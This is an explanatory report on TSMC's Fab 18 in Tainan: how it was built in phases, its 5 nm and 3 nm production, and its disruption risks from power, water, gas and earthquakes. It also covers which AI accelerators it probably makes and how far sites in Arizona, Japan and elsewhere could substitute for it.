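# TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan and the supply of AI chips

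## What Fab 18 is and how it was built

Fab 18 is a semiconductor factory in the Southern Taiwan Science Park in Tainan, a city in south-west Taiwan. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has made 5-nanometre-class chips there since 2020 and 3-nanometre-class chips since the end of 2022. Most of the leading AI accelerators, the processors on which companies train and run AI models, belong to one of these two classes, so the site is unusually important to the AI industry. It is hard to establish how important, because TSMC reports revenue by technology generation and does not publish output by product and plant. A figure for Fab 18 may therefore come from a TSMC disclosure, a press report, or an inference from the two, and these are not equally reliable.

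### A foundry and its terms

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. It has sold no chips under its own name since its founding in 1987, so that it never competes with its customers. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC counted 534 customers and 12,682 different products.

TSMC makes chips on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres (12 inches) across. Machines build many copies of a circuit on each wafer, layer by layer, and a saw then cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it has room for at most about 140 dies of 500 square millimetres, and in practice fewer, because some silicon is wasted at the round edge. Dies of that size have become common with the growth of AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, a trade-press article of June 2026,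 TSMC expects to ship six times as many dies above 500 square millimetres in 2026 as in 2022, and eleven times as many wafers for AI accelerators.

A fab is a chip factory. Its core is the cleanroom, a hall that keeps out dust, since a single speck is far larger than the features of a modern circuit and can ruin it. According to an account of a 2018 TSMC presentation published by Cadence, a company that sells chip-design software, TSMC acquires a large piece of land, puts up several buildings on it over a period of years, and uses the word "phase" for what any other company would call a fab. Fab 18 is in this sense a row of factories with a common name. TSMC's annual report lists a Fab 18A and a Fab 18B, both at 8 Beiyuan Road 2.

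TSMC uses the term GigaFab for its largest 300 mm sites, which have a capacity of more than 100,000 wafers a month, compared with about 25,000 for a "mega" fab and 10,000 for a "mini" fab. A central manufacturing system coordinates the GigaFabs, which lets TSMC shift work among them when demand changes and makes it easier for customers to approve the move. TSMC's website lists six GigaFabs, including Fab 18, but its annual report lists only four (Fabs 12, 14, 15 and 18). The report gives those four a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers a year, out of somewhat more than 17 million for the whole company.

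A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The names "5 nm" and "3 nm" are labels and need not match the size of anything on the chip. A newer node fits more transistors in the same area and uses less power for the same work. When the 3 nm process (N3) went into production, TSMC (2022) advertised up to 1.6 times the logic density of the 5 nm process (N5) and 30 to 35 per cent less power at the same speed. TSMC keeps refining each node, which produces a family of related processes. N4P, a faster member of the N5 family, and N3E, an enhanced version of N3, were both in their third year of volume production in 2025.

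These families stay in demand for a long time. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that N5 made up 33 per cent of the quarter's wafer revenue and N3 made up 30 per cent, while N2, the new 2 nm process, made up 3 per cent. The two families that Fab 18 makes thus brought in nearly two-thirds of wafer revenue, though not all of it came from Fab 18, since TSMC also makes N4 chips in Arizona.

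### The choice of Tainan

In 2017 it was far from certain that TSMC would build its 3 nm plant in Taiwan. According to the Taipei Times, the island was short of electricity, water and land, its environmental rules were strict, and there had been months of speculation that the company would build in the United States instead. TSMC had said it would disclose the site in the first half of 2018, but it named the Tainan park in a filing to the Taiwan Stock Exchange in September 2017. It cited its "cluster advantage" and the existing supply chain, and thanked the government for its "commitments to resolve any issues, including land, water, electricity and environmental protection".

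The cluster was an advantage. TSMC already ran Fab 14 in the same park, and the park accounted for 40 per cent of the company's revenue at the time. Still, the things TSMC thanked the government for match the reasons for going abroad item by item, so the government's promises were probably more than a courtesy. The plant needed uninterrupted power and water for decades, and only the state could undertake to supply them. From the start, TSMC named AI processors among the products it planned to make on the 3 nm process, along with high-performance and 5G processors.

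### From three phases to eight

On 26 January 2018 TSMC's founder and chairman, Morris Chang, led the groundbreaking for Phase 1 of Fab 18, which was built for the 5 nm process. TSMC (2018) planned three phases. Phase 1 would receive its equipment from the first quarter of 2019 and enter volume production in early 2020. Phase 2 would follow within the same year and Phase 3 in 2021. The plot measured 42 hectares, the floor area 950,000 square metres and the cleanrooms more than 160,000 square metres, or about 25 football pitches. TSMC estimated that, with all three phases in production, the site could process more than one million wafers a year and would employ 4,000 people.

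One million wafers a year from three phases is roughly 28,000 a month per phase, so each phase would count as a mega fab by TSMC's own classification. This supports the remark that one TSMC phase is about as big as another company's whole factory.

TSMC expected to invest more than NT$500 billion (about US$17 billion) in Fab 18. It also gave a figure of NT$700 billion for 5 nm technology, which the Taipei Times explained included NT$200 billion for research and development. Chang thought the factory could earn back its NT$500 billion within five years, on revenue of perhaps NT$1.5 trillion. The Taipei Times also reported that TSMC meant to use half of Fab 18's space for 3 nm lines, which turned out to matter more than the three-phase plan.

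N5 production began in 2020, as TSMC had planned. At the groundbreaking, Chang was confident of 3 nm chips "in three to four years", but TSMC held the ceremony at the site marking the start of N3 volume production nearly five years later, on 29 December 2022. The ceremony also celebrated the topping-out of Phase 8, when the building's frame reached its full height. TSMC put the cleanroom area of each of the eight phases at 58,000 square metres, about twice that of a standard logic fab. The total of 464,000 square metres is nearly three times the minimum in the 2018 plan.

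TSMC now estimated that total investment in Fab 18 would exceed NT$1.86 trillion, or about US$60 billion. The comparable figure from 2018 is the NT$500 billion for the factory itself, not the NT$700 billion that the Taipei Times used as its baseline. On that basis, investment grew by a factor of 3.7 while the number of phases grew by a factor of 2.7, so the average cost of a phase rose by about 40 per cent. This comparison is rough because TSMC gave both totals as minimums.

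Earlier that month, TSMC had announced a US$40 billion investment in Arizona, where it would make 4 nm and 3 nm chips, and many in Taiwan feared a loss of technology and talent. Chairman Mark Liu told guests at the Tainan ceremony that the company was taking "concrete action" to expand capacity in Taiwan. Tainan, which had won the 3 nm plant five years earlier, was several years ahead of Arizona in 3 nm production.

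TSMC did not assign a node to each of the eight phases in its two statements. Chen and Shen, in *TSMC gearing up for 3nm capacity expansion, 2nm fab construction*, reported in December 2022 that Phase 8 was for additional 3 nm capacity. Tom's Hardware counts four phases for N5 and four for N3, which matches the even division of space that TSMC intended in 2018. The table below combines these sources on the assumption that TSMC filled the phases in order, which is likely but which the company has not stated.

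| Phase | Process family | Volume production | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N5 | Early 2020 (plan); N5 production at the site did begin in 2020 | TSMC for the plan, Taipei Times for the start |
| 2 | N5 | 2020 (plan) | TSMC |
| 3 | N5 | 2021 (plan) | TSMC |
| 4 | N5 | No date | Inference from the count by Tom's Hardware |
| 5–7 | N3 | From December 2022 for N3 as a whole, with no dates for single phases | TSMC for the date; the phases are an inference |
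| 8 | N3 | After December 2022, when the frame was complete | TSMC for the building, Chen and Shen for the node |

The even split was never rigid, and it has become less so now that TSMC is converting some N5 tools to N3.

Building Fab 18 in phases on one site concentrates production there. Tom's Hardware cites reports that TSMC introduced the first version of N3 at two or three phases of Fab 18 in 2023 and reached about 60,000 wafer starts a month by the end of that year. If a line is contaminated or a tool fails in one phase, the others can keep running, but an earthquake or a power failure can affect the whole site at once. TSMC makes N2 in both Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, at opposite ends of Taiwan, a safeguard that N3 lacked in its first years.

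### New fabs in Tainan

In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that TSMC normally stops adding capacity once a node reaches its target, and gives the newest process priority on land in Taiwan because it has to stay close to research and development. TSMC made an exception for N3 because of demand for AI chips. Wei said it was adding a 3 nm fab "to our GIGAFAB cluster in Tainan Science Park", with volume production in the first half of 2027. Focus Taiwan gave the same date but described the addition as new production lines. In July, Wei listed the fab as one of three additional 3 nm fabs worldwide, with the others in Arizona and Japan, and said TSMC was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years.

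Three months later, on 15 October 2026, TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028. Wei attributed the decision to strong customer demand, according to Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) confirms that this fab is in addition to the building due in 2027. Neither TSMC nor the city has disclosed what the 2028 fab will cost or how many wafers it will process.

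It is unclear whether these buildings belong to Fab 18. Wei did not name the fab in his prepared remarks in April and July, and reports of the October announcement mention only Tainan. The term "GIGAFAB cluster" is ambiguous because the park has two adjacent GigaFabs, Fab 14 and Fab 18. The N3 tools and the people who run them are at Fab 18, so it would be natural for the new buildings to be its ninth and tenth phases. Until TSMC confirms this, it is safer to count eight phases as Fab 18 and treat the new fabs as additions to the Tainan cluster.

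A third project is easier to distinguish from Fab 18. In March 2026 the Taipei Times described planning documents that TSMC had submitted for environmental review. They covered a fab on 15.46 hectares in Development Block A, with about 8 hectares for production, some 1,400 direct jobs and completion in 2028. TSMC did not specify then whether the plant would use its 2 nm process, but by October the city government was calling it a 2 nm fab. Citing a city statement, 于 (2026) reported in *台積電臺南蓋新廠！市府：全力協助水電與建廠* that TSMC had signed a contract in June to use the land and had started building in Anding District. Both accounts refer to Block A, and they almost certainly describe one project. The district name is weak evidence that the fab is separate from Fab 18, because the science park also extends into Anding. Land ownership is better evidence, since the city owns the plot and TSMC had never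 before built on land owned by a local government. The Anding fab has its own plot and a different node, so it is not an extension of Fab 18 in any ordinary sense.

According to the same city statement, TSMC has completed 20 wafer, packaging and testing plants in Tainan, invested more than NT$1.86 trillion and created more than 11,300 direct jobs. TSMC gave the same investment and job figures in December 2022 for Fab 18 alone. The city most likely applied an old total for one site to all 20 plants, in which case it understates what TSMC has spent in Tainan. Because the city uses the investment figure to cover every TSMC plant there, it cannot serve as an up-to-date figure for Fab 18, and TSMC's 2022 statement remains the better basis.

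The authorities still offer land, water and power in return for new fabs. After the October announcement, the city promised help with all three and faster permits. On 2 November 2026, Wu Cheng-wen, who heads the national government's science and technology council, told a conference of circuit designers that the government plans another very large science park in Tainan, with construction to begin in 2027. IT之家's *中国台湾地区拟在台南建设大型科学园区，因应 1nm 晶圆厂建设需求* (2026) links the plan to the need for sites for 1 nm fabs.

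## How the plant processes wafers and what interrupts it

A wafer enters Fab 18 as a blank disc of silicon and leaves some months later covered with finished dies. It goes through about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of them belong to a short cycle of operations that the plant repeats for each layer of the chip.

### One wafer, layer by layer

The cycle starts with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor on the wafer, usually from a gas. A second machine coats the film with a light-sensitive material called photoresist. A lithography machine then projects the layer's pattern onto the photoresist, and a developing liquid washes part of it away. The remaining photoresist shields the film beneath it while reactive gases etch away the exposed parts. The plant then strips the photoresist, cleans the wafer and checks that the lines are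 the right width and align exactly with the layer below. The first layers form the transistors, and later layers form the metal wiring that connects them.

Wafers travel in batches of 25, but a lithography machine exposes them one at a time, so most of the batch is waiting. Tom's Hardware reports that Atsuyoshi Koike, who heads the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, wants to handle wafers singly at every step, which would get them through the plant faster but use the tools less efficiently. TSMC appears to be keeping its batches. It tries to cut idle time with scheduling software and uses AI to work out when a chamber needs cleaning.

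TSMC's inventory gives a rough idea of how long a wafer spends in production. On the October 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang put inventory at 82 days. A foundry makes chips to order, so most of its inventory is wafers still in production. The figure covers old and new nodes together, but it suggests that about three months is a reasonable working assumption for an N5 or N3 wafer.

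### From N5 to N3

The finest layers of both families need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The wavelength of light limits how small a feature it can print, and older lithography machines use light of 193 nanometres. To print finer lines with them, a fab has to split one layer into several patterns and print them in turn, with extra deposition and etching each time. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can often print the same layer in one exposure, but it is hard to produce and handle. The machine makes it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors.

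N3 uses EUV for more layers than N5 does. Most of its gain in density is in the logic, since memory cells shrink much less. Both families use finFETs, transistors in which the current runs through a thin upright fin of silicon. TSMC switched to a different kind of transistor with N2.

This continuity is one reason TSMC can turn N5 lines into N3 lines. Tom's Hardware reports that N3 reuses 85 to 90 per cent of the tools for N5. The other reason is location. Much of the capacity for both families is at Fab 18, so TSMC does not have to ship machines across the island or train a new workforce. TSMC has also made the two families' equipment more alike and plans their production together, and it says these changes have raised their combined capacity at the site.

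Converting 4nm lines to 3nm mainly saves TSMC time. Wei told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, according to TSMC's transcript. Wccftech's *TSMC reportedly converting its 4nm node capacity into 3nm chip production lines*, which relies on an unnamed Taiwanese publication, gives six to twelve months for a conversion. Even if that estimate is optimistic, conversion is the only way to add much N3 capacity before the new Tainan fab opens in 2027.

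TSMC gives up N5 output to make more N3 wafers, but does not publish how much. It probably loses somewhat more than one N5 wafer for each N3 wafer it gains, because an N3 wafer needs more processing and occupies the tools for longer. Wccftech's account suggests that TSMC could spare some N5 output because phone makers other than Apple had lowered their forecasts for 4 nm chips.

The revenue figures are consistent with this. N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 36 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 28 per cent in the third, while N3's share rose from 25 to 33 per cent. TSMC's total revenue grew from US$35.9 billion to US$46.7 billion over the same period. If wafers made up a constant share of that total, N5 revenue was about the same in both quarters and N3 revenue rose by some 70 per cent. N5 revenue has therefore been steady so far, although higher prices or a shift to more expensive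 products could be offsetting a fall in the number of wafers.

### How many wafers

A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of new wafers that enter production. TSMC does not disclose this number for N3, so the figures below come from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed suppliers. The main sources are the market-research firm TrendForce; TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026); and *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), which cites a Taiwanese newspaper on plans that TSMC had shared with its suppliers.

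| Period | N3 wafers a month, all TSMC sites | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | About 60,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | 정 |
| First half of 2026 | Nearly 150,000 | TrendForce |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 | TechNode |
| Early fourth quarter of 2026 | 180,000 (forecast) | TrendForce |
| Mid-2027 | 210,000 (forecast) | 정 |

The two estimates for early 2026 are closer than they seem, since one covers a half-year of growth and the other covers only the later part of that half-year. All the estimates are for TSMC as a whole, so they are an upper limit for Fab 18. TechNode calls Fab 18 the primary base for N3, and the N3 fabs in Arizona and Japan have yet to open, so most of these wafers are probably made in Tainan.

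The N3 estimates also seem too high for the size of the plant. TSMC's 2018 plan implied about 28,000 wafers a month for each phase, and the newsletter Global Semi Research uses 25,000. At those rates, four N3 phases would process 100,000 to 112,000 wafers a month, and all eight phases 200,000 to 224,000. An N3 total of 180,000 would leave N5 with little more than one phase, which seems inconsistent with N5's steady revenue. Either a phase now processes more wafers than it used to, or other fabs do part of the N3 work, or the estimates are too high. TSMC's remarks support the first two explanations, at least partly. Wei spoke of getting more wafers out of existing fabs and of "flexible capacity support" among N7, N5 and N3.

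Global Semi Research also expects equipment to be installed in a "Phase 9" of Fab 18B in early 2027, with mass production starting late in the second quarter at the earliest. This matches TSMC's date for the first of the new Tainan fabs and makes it more likely that that fab belongs to Fab 18, though a newsletter is weaker evidence than confirmation from TSMC. The newsletter also forecasts another 25,000 N3 wafers a month from a refitted part of Fab 15, TSMC's site in Taichung.

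### Power, water and gas

A fab runs day and night and cannot pause the way an assembly line can. Electricity drives the vacuum pumps, the lasers and the fans that keep the cleanroom air free of dust. If the voltage drops even for a fraction of a second, a tool may stop halfway through a step and spoil the wafers inside. TSMC acknowledges in its annual report for 2024 that outages, dips and surges have occasionally interrupted its operations, some caused by other users of the same grid. The company also estimated that its electricity rate in Taiwan from April 2024 was 25 per cent above the 2023 rate.

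The plant also needs a constant supply of water to rinse wafers repeatedly between steps. Tap water would leave minerals and particles on the wafers, so the plant first removes almost all impurities. Southern Taiwan suffers from droughts, and the annual report warns that rationing could interrupt production or delay new fabs. TSMC has responded by using less water in its processes and helping to build plants that turn household waste water into industrial supply. This reclaimed water remains available when reservoirs are low, as long as households still have water to use.

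Almost every step uses gases. Taiwan News lists thin-film deposition, etching, cleaning and surface treatment as processes that depend on them. Helium, which does not react with other materials, carries heat away from the wafer in some of these processes. Hydrogen helps keep tin off the mirrors of EUV machines.

In the spring of 2026, a war in the Middle East put two of these supplies in doubt. Producers extract helium from natural gas, and Qatar is a leading exporter of both helium and liquefied natural gas (LNG), which Taiwan burns to generate much of its electricity. On TSMC's call on 16 April, Huang said the company bought helium and hydrogen from several regions, had safety stocks and expected no near-term effect on its operations. He did not say how large the safety stocks were. For LNG, he cited the government's announcement of enough supply "through at least May", about six weeks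 ahead. He warned that prices of some chemicals and gases would probably rise, and said it was too early to estimate how much this would reduce profits.

The disruption does not seem to have reached the fabs. TSMC's second-quarter revenue was at the top of its forecast range, and its gross margin of 67.7 per cent was slightly above the range. Third-quarter revenue beat the forecast. Huang and Wei did not mention gases or LNG again in their prepared remarks in July or October, and when the gross margin fell in the third quarter, Huang attributed the fall mainly to the start of N2 production. This is good evidence that production continued, but weaker evidence about how close TSMC came to a shortage, because the company has not said how much of its stocks it used.

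### The earthquake of 21 January 2025

Earthquakes have done more visible damage. At 12:17 a.m. on 21 January 2025, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck Dapu, a township in Chiayi County, just north of Tainan. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* reports that TSMC evacuated its central and southern sites and halted production. The shaking reached level 5 on Taiwan's intensity scale in the Southern Taiwan Science Park, compared with level 3 in Hsinchu. Inspectors found the buildings sound and the power and water running. The problem was the tools, because a machine that positions patterns to within nanometres may need recalibration even after a jolt that doesn't damage the building.

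Fab 18 was fully back in operation by 23 January, according to a Liberty Times report in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025). It was still unclear when Fab 14, the older plant in the same park, would recover. Suppliers told the newspaper that the earthquake had affected 30 to 40 per cent of the equipment at Fab 18 and about half of it at Fab 14. They attributed the difference to Fab 18's newer, more earthquake-resistant construction.

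On 10 February TSMC (2025) confirmed that the earthquake and its aftershocks had caused no structural damage but had forced it to scrap "a certain number of wafers in process". It estimated the loss at NT$5.3 billion (about US$160 million) after insurance. It expected first-quarter revenue near the bottom of its forecast range of US$25 billion to US$25.8 billion, but left its full-year forecast unchanged.

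TSMC never gave the number of wafers affected, and press estimates, all based on sources outside the company, vary widely. Tom's Hardware, citing the German site ComputerBase, reported 10,000 to 20,000 across all the affected fabs. The Liberty Times reported 25,000 to 30,000 at Fab 18 and more than 30,000 at Fab 14, for a total that could exceed 60,000. The lower estimate appeared first, before TSMC could have inspected every batch. The reports also count different things, since "affected" wafers, unlike scrapped ones, may still be usable.

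The number of wafers can't be worked out from the financial loss, which comes to about US$16,000 per wafer for 10,000 wafers or about US$2,700 for 60,000. Either could be right, because the wafers were at different stages of processing, insurance covered part of their value, and some of the money presumably went on repairs.

Sources also disagree about what Fab 14 makes. Tom's Hardware, citing TrendForce, says it makes 4 nm and 5 nm chips, but the Liberty Times report that TrendForce carries says it makes older nodes. TrendForce describes the output of the Tainan fabs only as a group, ranging from mature processes to 3 nm, which may have caused the confusion. The Liberty Times version fits better with TSMC's description of Fab 18 as its site for N5. If it is correct, about half of the wafers in the higher estimate were not for leading AI chips.

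An earthquake in April 2024 was much stronger, at magnitude 7.1 according to the Commercial Times, but it cost TSMC only about NT$3 billion after insurance. Magnitude measures the energy released at the source, while damage to a factory depends on the shaking at its site. The 2024 earthquake began off Hualien on the east coast, across Taiwan's central mountains from Tainan. TSMC has since improved how it anchors its tools and the devices that isolate them from vibration, and it builds these changes into new fabs.

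### Why a short stoppage costs more than its length

A two-day stoppage at Fab 18 delays every wafer by two days, which is a small loss. Scrapping a wafer causes a longer delay because the plant has to start again with a blank disc. If a wafer is scrapped in its last week, the plant loses three months of processing, and the customer waits about that long for a replacement even if the machines restart the next morning.

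At full capacity, Fab 18's eight phases, each processing 25,000 to 28,000 wafers a month, would start about 7,000 wafers a day. The Liberty Times reported that the January earthquake ruined 25,000 to 30,000 wafers at the plant, which would equal about four days of starts. Adding the two-day halt brings the total loss, by this rough estimate, to nearly a week of output. Because processing takes three months, about 600,000 wafers would be in the plant at any moment, and the earthquake would have ruined only about 5 per cent of them. An interruption that ruined half would destroy six weeks of production, even if the power came back quickly.

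How much of this reaches customers depends on spare capacity. In January 2025 TrendForce expected no significant disruption, partly because the mature lines in Tainan were running at only 70 to 80 per cent of capacity and most advanced wafers were going into customers' inventories. N3 has no spare capacity in 2026, so TSMC can replace a ruined wafer only by delaying another.

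## Which AI chips come from Fab 18 and what could be made elsewhere

TSMC does not disclose whose wafers are in Fab 18, but an outsider can work out much of it. A chip's designer usually names the manufacturing process. That narrows down the site, because TSMC runs each leading process in very few places, but the exact site is nearly always an inference.

### From process name to factory

The H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022, is the clearest case of an AI chip from Fab 18. TSMC makes it on a version of its 5 nm (N5) process adapted for Nvidia, which Nvidia calls 4N. The only known large-scale source of N5-family wafers outside Tainan is TSMC's first Arizona fab, which began commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. The H100s of the first two years of the AI boom therefore almost certainly came from Fab 18.

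Nvidia says Blackwell, the H100's successor, is made on the 4NP process, which also belongs to the N5 family. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* places both Blackwell and AMD's MI300 series in that family. Blackwell has had two sources since October 2025, when Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona. A Blackwell GPU sold in 2026 could come from Fab 18 or Arizona, and neither company publishes the share made at each site.

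For a 3 nm chip, the process is a better guide to where it is made, because TSMC's N3 fabs in Arizona and Japan have not opened yet. Designers often don't specify the version of 3 nm, such as N3E or N3P, but this hardly matters for the location. Amazon describes Trainium3 as its first 3 nm AI chip. Press reports consistently say that Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, uses N3P. Another Taiwanese fab may do some of the work on any of these chips, because TSMC lets its N7, N5 and N3 lines support one another.

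Google's TPUs are the hardest to trace, because Google tends not to name the process used to make them. Outside analysts place Ironwood, the seventh generation, in the N3 family. For the eighth generation, announced in April 2026, some reports name N3 and others N2.

AMD has begun to move away from Fab 18. Its accelerators combine several kinds of die, and AMD says the compute dies in the MI455X, which it planned to ship in the second half of 2026, use a 2 nm process. TSMC makes its 2 nm (N2) wafers in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. But the MI455X also contains 3 nm dies, so AMD still needs N3 wafers to make it.

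| Accelerator | Process | Likely site | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 4N (N5 family) | Fab 18 | Strong: Nvidia names the process, and Arizona opened only in late 2024 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 4NP (N5 family) | Fab 18 and Arizona | Strong for the process and for Arizona as a second source; the split is unknown |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3 family, reportedly N3P | Fab 18 | Fairly strong: consistent press reports on the process |
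| Google TPU, seventh generation | N3 family, reportedly | Fab 18 | Weak: analysts' reports only |
| Google TPU, eighth generation | N3 or N2 | Unclear | Weak: reports conflict |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 3 nm | Fab 18 | Fairly strong: Amazon names the node |
| AMD MI300X | N5 for compute dies, N6 for base dies | Fab 18 for compute dies | Strong for the process, fairly strong for the site |
| AMD MI350 series | N3 family for compute dies, N6 for base dies | Fab 18 for compute dies | Fairly strong: AMD names the node |
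| AMD MI455X | 2 nm for compute dies, 3 nm for other dies | Hsinchu or Kaohsiung for compute dies, Fab 18 for the 3 nm dies | Fairly strong: AMD names both nodes |

### How many accelerators come from one wafer

AI accelerators use up wafers quickly because their dies are so large. A common formula estimates how many whole dies fit on a wafer of diameter d if each die has area S:

candidate dies ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

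The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. The second corrects for the incomplete dies around the edge by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. Nvidia gives the area of the H100 die as 814 square millimetres. On a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 86.8 and the second is 23.4, which leaves about 63 candidate dies. The formula ignores the narrow gaps where the saw cuts, so the true number may be slightly lower.

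Not all 63 dies will work. TSMC does not publish its current defect rate, but suppose that defects fall at random, at an average of 0.1 per square centimetre. An H100 die would have 0.81 defects on average and about a 44 per cent chance of having none (e^(−0.81)), so the wafer would yield about 28 perfect dies. At the same defect rate, about 90 per cent of dies of 100 square millimetres would be perfect, which is why the same wafer is much more productive for phone chips.

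Nvidia can also sell many of the imperfect dies. The full H100 design has 144 identical processing units, but the main version uses only 132. If a defect disables one unit, Nvidia can switch it off and still sell the die. At the assumed defect rate, another 23 dies would have exactly one defect. If Nvidia could sell all of them, the wafer would yield 51 sellable dies. Some defects hit parts that have no spare, but some dies with two or more defects are still usable, so 51 is a reasonable working figure.

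Each Blackwell GPU contains two dies, both about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. If the dies are the size of the H100's, 63 candidate dies make at most 31 GPUs, and 51 sellable dies make about 25. Testing the dies before joining them avoids wasting a good die by pairing it with a bad one, but a mistake during assembly wastes both dies and often the attached memory.

At 25 GPUs per wafer, a million Blackwells take about 40,000 wafers. One phase of Fab 18, at 25,000 to 28,000 wafers a month, could process that many in about six weeks. A modest second site can therefore matter a great deal. Every 10,000 wafers a month of capacity in Arizona would be enough for about 250,000 two-die GPUs a month, if yields were the same and that capacity were used for nothing else.

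### Fab 18's share of TSMC's revenue

Revenue is the best official measure of how much TSMC depends on the two families. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Huang said that N3 brought in 33 per cent of wafer revenue in the third quarter, N5 28 per cent, N7 10 per cent and N2 8 per cent. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) reports the same shares. N3 and N5 together made up 61 per cent.

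That is more than Fab 18's share, because the N5 figure includes the Arizona fab. If Arizona brought in between a tenth and a quarter of N5 revenue, and Tainan all of N3 revenue, Fab 18 would account for 54 to 58 per cent of wafer revenue. The range for Arizona is a guess, but it has little effect on the result because N3 now brings in more revenue than N5.

The 61 per cent from N3 and N5 includes phone chips as well as AI chips. Phone chips brought in 21 per cent of TSMC's total revenue in the quarter. If all of them were made on N3 or N5, they would make up between a third and two-fifths of the two families' revenue, depending on how much TSMC earned from work other than wafers. The real proportion is lower, since phone makers also buy chips made on N2 and older processes. High-performance computing made up 68 per cent of total revenue, but besides AI accelerators this category includes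 server processors and network chips for both AI and ordinary data centres.

The two families had almost the same combined share a year earlier. TSMC (2025) reported 23 per cent for N3 and 37 per cent for N5 in the third quarter of 2025, a total of 60 per cent. TSMC's revenue has since risen by 41 per cent in US dollars, so N3 revenue has roughly doubled, provided that wafers kept the same share of total revenue. In 2025 heise online still named phone chips from Apple and MediaTek as the typical 3 nm products. Newer AI accelerators are now also made at 3 nm, so AI companies depend on both halves of Fab 18, whereas a few years ago they depended mainly on the N5 half.

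### Arizona

Fab 21 in Phoenix is the only TSMC site outside Taiwan that already makes leading AI chips. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the site's first fab was increasing its 4 nm output and contributing to profits. Because this fab uses the same process family as Fab 18, Nvidia can have Blackwell made there without redesigning it. TSMC and Nvidia still have to confirm that the Arizona wafers match the Tainan ones, but this takes far less time than developing a new chip.

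TSMC's Arizona site cannot make N3 chips yet. TSMC had planned to start production in its second fab there in 2028, but in January 2026, under pressure from American customers, it moved the date up to the second half of 2027, Focus Taiwan reported. By October the building was complete and TSMC was installing tools. On that month's earnings call, Wei narrowed the production date to the third quarter of 2027. If the fab takes the usual one to two years to reach full production, it will become a full second source for Rubin-class chips in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

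Chen reports that TSMC plans to move equipment into the third fab in September 2027 and is preparing the site for the fourth. In July TSMC announced another US$100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total to US$265 billion. The new money is for packaging plants and for fabs that will run 2 nm and newer processes. According to TSMC's transcript, Wei spoke of "additional four or more fabs" but gave no timetable, saying it depended on the market. In October he said TSMC had sent a team to assess sites in Texas. TSMC was also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, but only if TSMC ran the plant itself.

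Time seems to be a bigger obstacle than cost to production overseas. TSMC announced the Arizona project in 2020, and commercial production began more than four years later. Huang expects the overseas fabs to lower TSMC's gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points in the next several years. TSMC can afford this because its gross margin is 66 per cent.

A new N3 fab also adds little spare capacity while demand exceeds supply. An analyst on the July call suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer processes was 30 to 50 per cent above supply. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". While the gap lasts, customers will fill the Arizona fab as soon as it opens. If production in Tainan then stopped, TSMC could prioritise the most important orders in Arizona, but it would have to take the wafers from other customers.

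### Kumamoto and the 2 nm plants

TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, will also run N3, with volume production due in 2028. It would put some N3 capacity outside Taiwan and the United States, but TSMC has not disclosed which customers the fab will serve. The new Tainan fabs will also add N3 capacity, but in the same city as Fab 18.

TSMC expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, but the N2 plants at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung can't simply take over wafers from Fab 18. N2 uses a different type of transistor, so to move an N3 chip to N2, a designer has to redo its physical layout, test it and order new masks (the plates that carry the pattern for each layer). The N2 plants will therefore reduce dependence on Fab 18 gradually, as designers choose N2 for new products, and will hardly help customers whose current chips are on N3.

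How much this shift reduces the risk depends on the kind of interruption. An earthquake under Tainan might not stop production in Hsinchu, at the other end of the island, but Kaohsiung is close enough to Tainan that one earthquake could affect both. The shift to N2 does not reduce dependence on Taiwan as a whole.

### Samsung and Intel

Only two other companies outside China, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States, offer processes that come close to N3 and N2. Both are building or running advanced fabs in the United States, and both are competing for TSMC's customers. When an analyst asked about them in July, Wei said that choosing a process and bringing it to volume production takes about five years, because the customer has to understand the technology, try it out on test chips and prepare capacity with the foundry.

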